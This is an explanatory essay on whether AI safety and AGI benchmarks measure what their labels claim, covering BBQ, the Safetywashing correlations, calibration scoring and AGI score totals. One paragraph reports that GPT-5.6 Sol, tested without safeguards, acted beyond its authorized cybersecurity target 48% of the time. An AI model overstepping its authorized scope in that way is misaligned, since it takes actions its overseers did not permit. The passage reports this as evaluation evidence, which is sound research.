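The social bias benchmark BBQ shows how a label can mislead. Some of its items are ambiguous, like the one about Maria and John at the gym. Others, called disambiguated items, supply the missing information, so the model only has to read the passage and use it. BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers more often report accuracy.

A model can become more accurate without becoming less inclined to stereotype. Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 items correctly and 15 of its 20 errors follow a stereotype. Model B answers 90 correctly and 9 of its 10 errors follow a stereotype. Model B is better in that it gives fewer stereotyped answers in total, but a larger share of its errors follow the stereotype (90%, compared with 75%), so it could give more stereotyped answers than A on harder questions.

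When Desai and colleagues checked the "bias" label, they found that BBQ-accuracy's correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks. The difference was 0.12 among the older models and 0.18 among the newer ones.

The same check doesn't support relabelling every safety benchmark as a capability benchmark. For OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal, the differences for reasoning, knowledge and comprehension were all between −0.62 and −0.52, so its current label fits much better than any of those three. But another label can easily fit better than "bias", because many of the bias benchmarks hardly agree with one another. The check also can't show that BBQ-accuracy measures reasoning in particular, since reasoning and knowledge benchmarks were indistinguishable in the same data. "General capability" might describe BBQ-accuracy just as well.

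Desai and colleagues also checked which of their benchmarks developers had reported in recent releases. BBQ-accuracy was the only bias benchmark reported for GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026), and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Someone comparing GPT-5 with an earlier model on this score might conclude that GPT-5 was less biased when it was only better at reading and answering the questions.

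### Safety scores that follow general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues had already found this problem in many safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, which was the first principal component of the models' results on 12 benchmarks such as MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark, reversing safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

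| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, disambiguated items | Bias | 0.77 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Bias | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous items | Bias | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behaviour in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

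About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, measured as the first principal component of scores on the capability benchmarks. That component captured 70.8% of the variance in those scores, so a typical capability benchmark would correlate with it at about √0.708, or 0.84. ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated with it almost as strongly.

More capable models did better on BBQ's disambiguated items, where the passage contains the answer, but tended to do worse on the ambiguous items, where it doesn't. Ren and colleagues considered the ambiguous items a reasonable test of bias and the disambiguated ones only a comparison. They noted that developers such as Google DeepMind had nonetheless reported results on the disambiguated items as evidence of safety. They call this "safetywashing", which means presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

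A high correlation doesn't prove that a safety benchmark is worthless. More capable models may really repeat fewer misconceptions. Ren and colleagues accept that some safety problems will shrink as models improve, and conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that greater capability won't solve. The models differed greatly in scale, and TruthfulQA correlated at 0.83 with training computation, so scale could produce much of the agreement, as it could between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks.

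Sometimes the scoring rule itself produces the correlation. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that is always 95% sure and right 95% of the time has a Brier score of 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475, while one that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time scores 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate model gets a much better score. Across models, Ren and colleagues found that calibration on MMLU correlated with accuracy at 0.96 when they used the Brier score, but only at 0.20 when they used a measure of calibration error alone.

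OpenAI's description of Astra as the most "aligned" model needs similar scrutiny. One of OpenAI's tests gave models difficult or impossible cybersecurity tasks. Without production safeguards, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. This is strong evidence that Astra behaves better on that test, but two models are too few to tell whether the score generally rises with capability. Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report how their scores correlate with capability.

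### Definitions that add up abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities, based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human intelligence, at up to 10 points each, and a total of 100 points is AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
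|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging the ten scores treats the abilities as independent and lets strength in one make up for the absence of another. The second objection is right. Reynolds (2025) points out in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system with 90% on speed would get 9 points toward its total even if it couldn't retain any new information. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a total of 90% could hide a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside it.

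The total doesn't require the abilities to be independent, though. If mathematics and reading scores always rose together from one model to the next, each score would still show how much of its own set of tasks a model could do, and the total would still summarize them. GPT-5's zero for memory storage is also enough to show that the model doesn't meet the definition, whatever the correlations between abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, because the definition requires parity across the whole profile.

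The total depends on the abilities included and their weights. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same model of human intelligence but gives half the weight to a single sensory and motor domain. A system that scored zero in that domain and was perfect in every other would get only 0.5 out of 1. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities, so a lack of motor skills would not lower its total.

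Treating the ten scores as measures of ten separate faculties needs more evidence. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), for example, reduces a model's scores from Hendrycks and colleagues to two cognitive dimensions, leaving out vision and hearing. This grouping may be right, but it needs support from how AI models' scores vary. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits this type of definition with drawing on a century of test construction. But those tests were developed for people, and Ilić and Gignac's data on language models didn't support the four human abilities they tried to measure.

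Hendrycks and colleagues describe the abilities as "deeply interdependent", and some of the scores overlap. They attribute GPT-4's lower reading and writing score partly to its imprecise working memory. Several of the speed tests also require a model to process images or sound, so a weakness in either can lower the speed score too. The published scores cover only two models, too few to estimate how the abilities vary together. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, seven scores rose and three stayed the same. A general ability could explain this pattern, and so could a developer working on many abilities at once.

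There is already a strong case that some of the ten abilities are separate. GPT-4 could answer many factual questions but couldn't process sound at all, which shows that a model can have knowledge without hearing. The case is weaker for knowledge, reasoning and reading, because models can use all three to answer the same written question.
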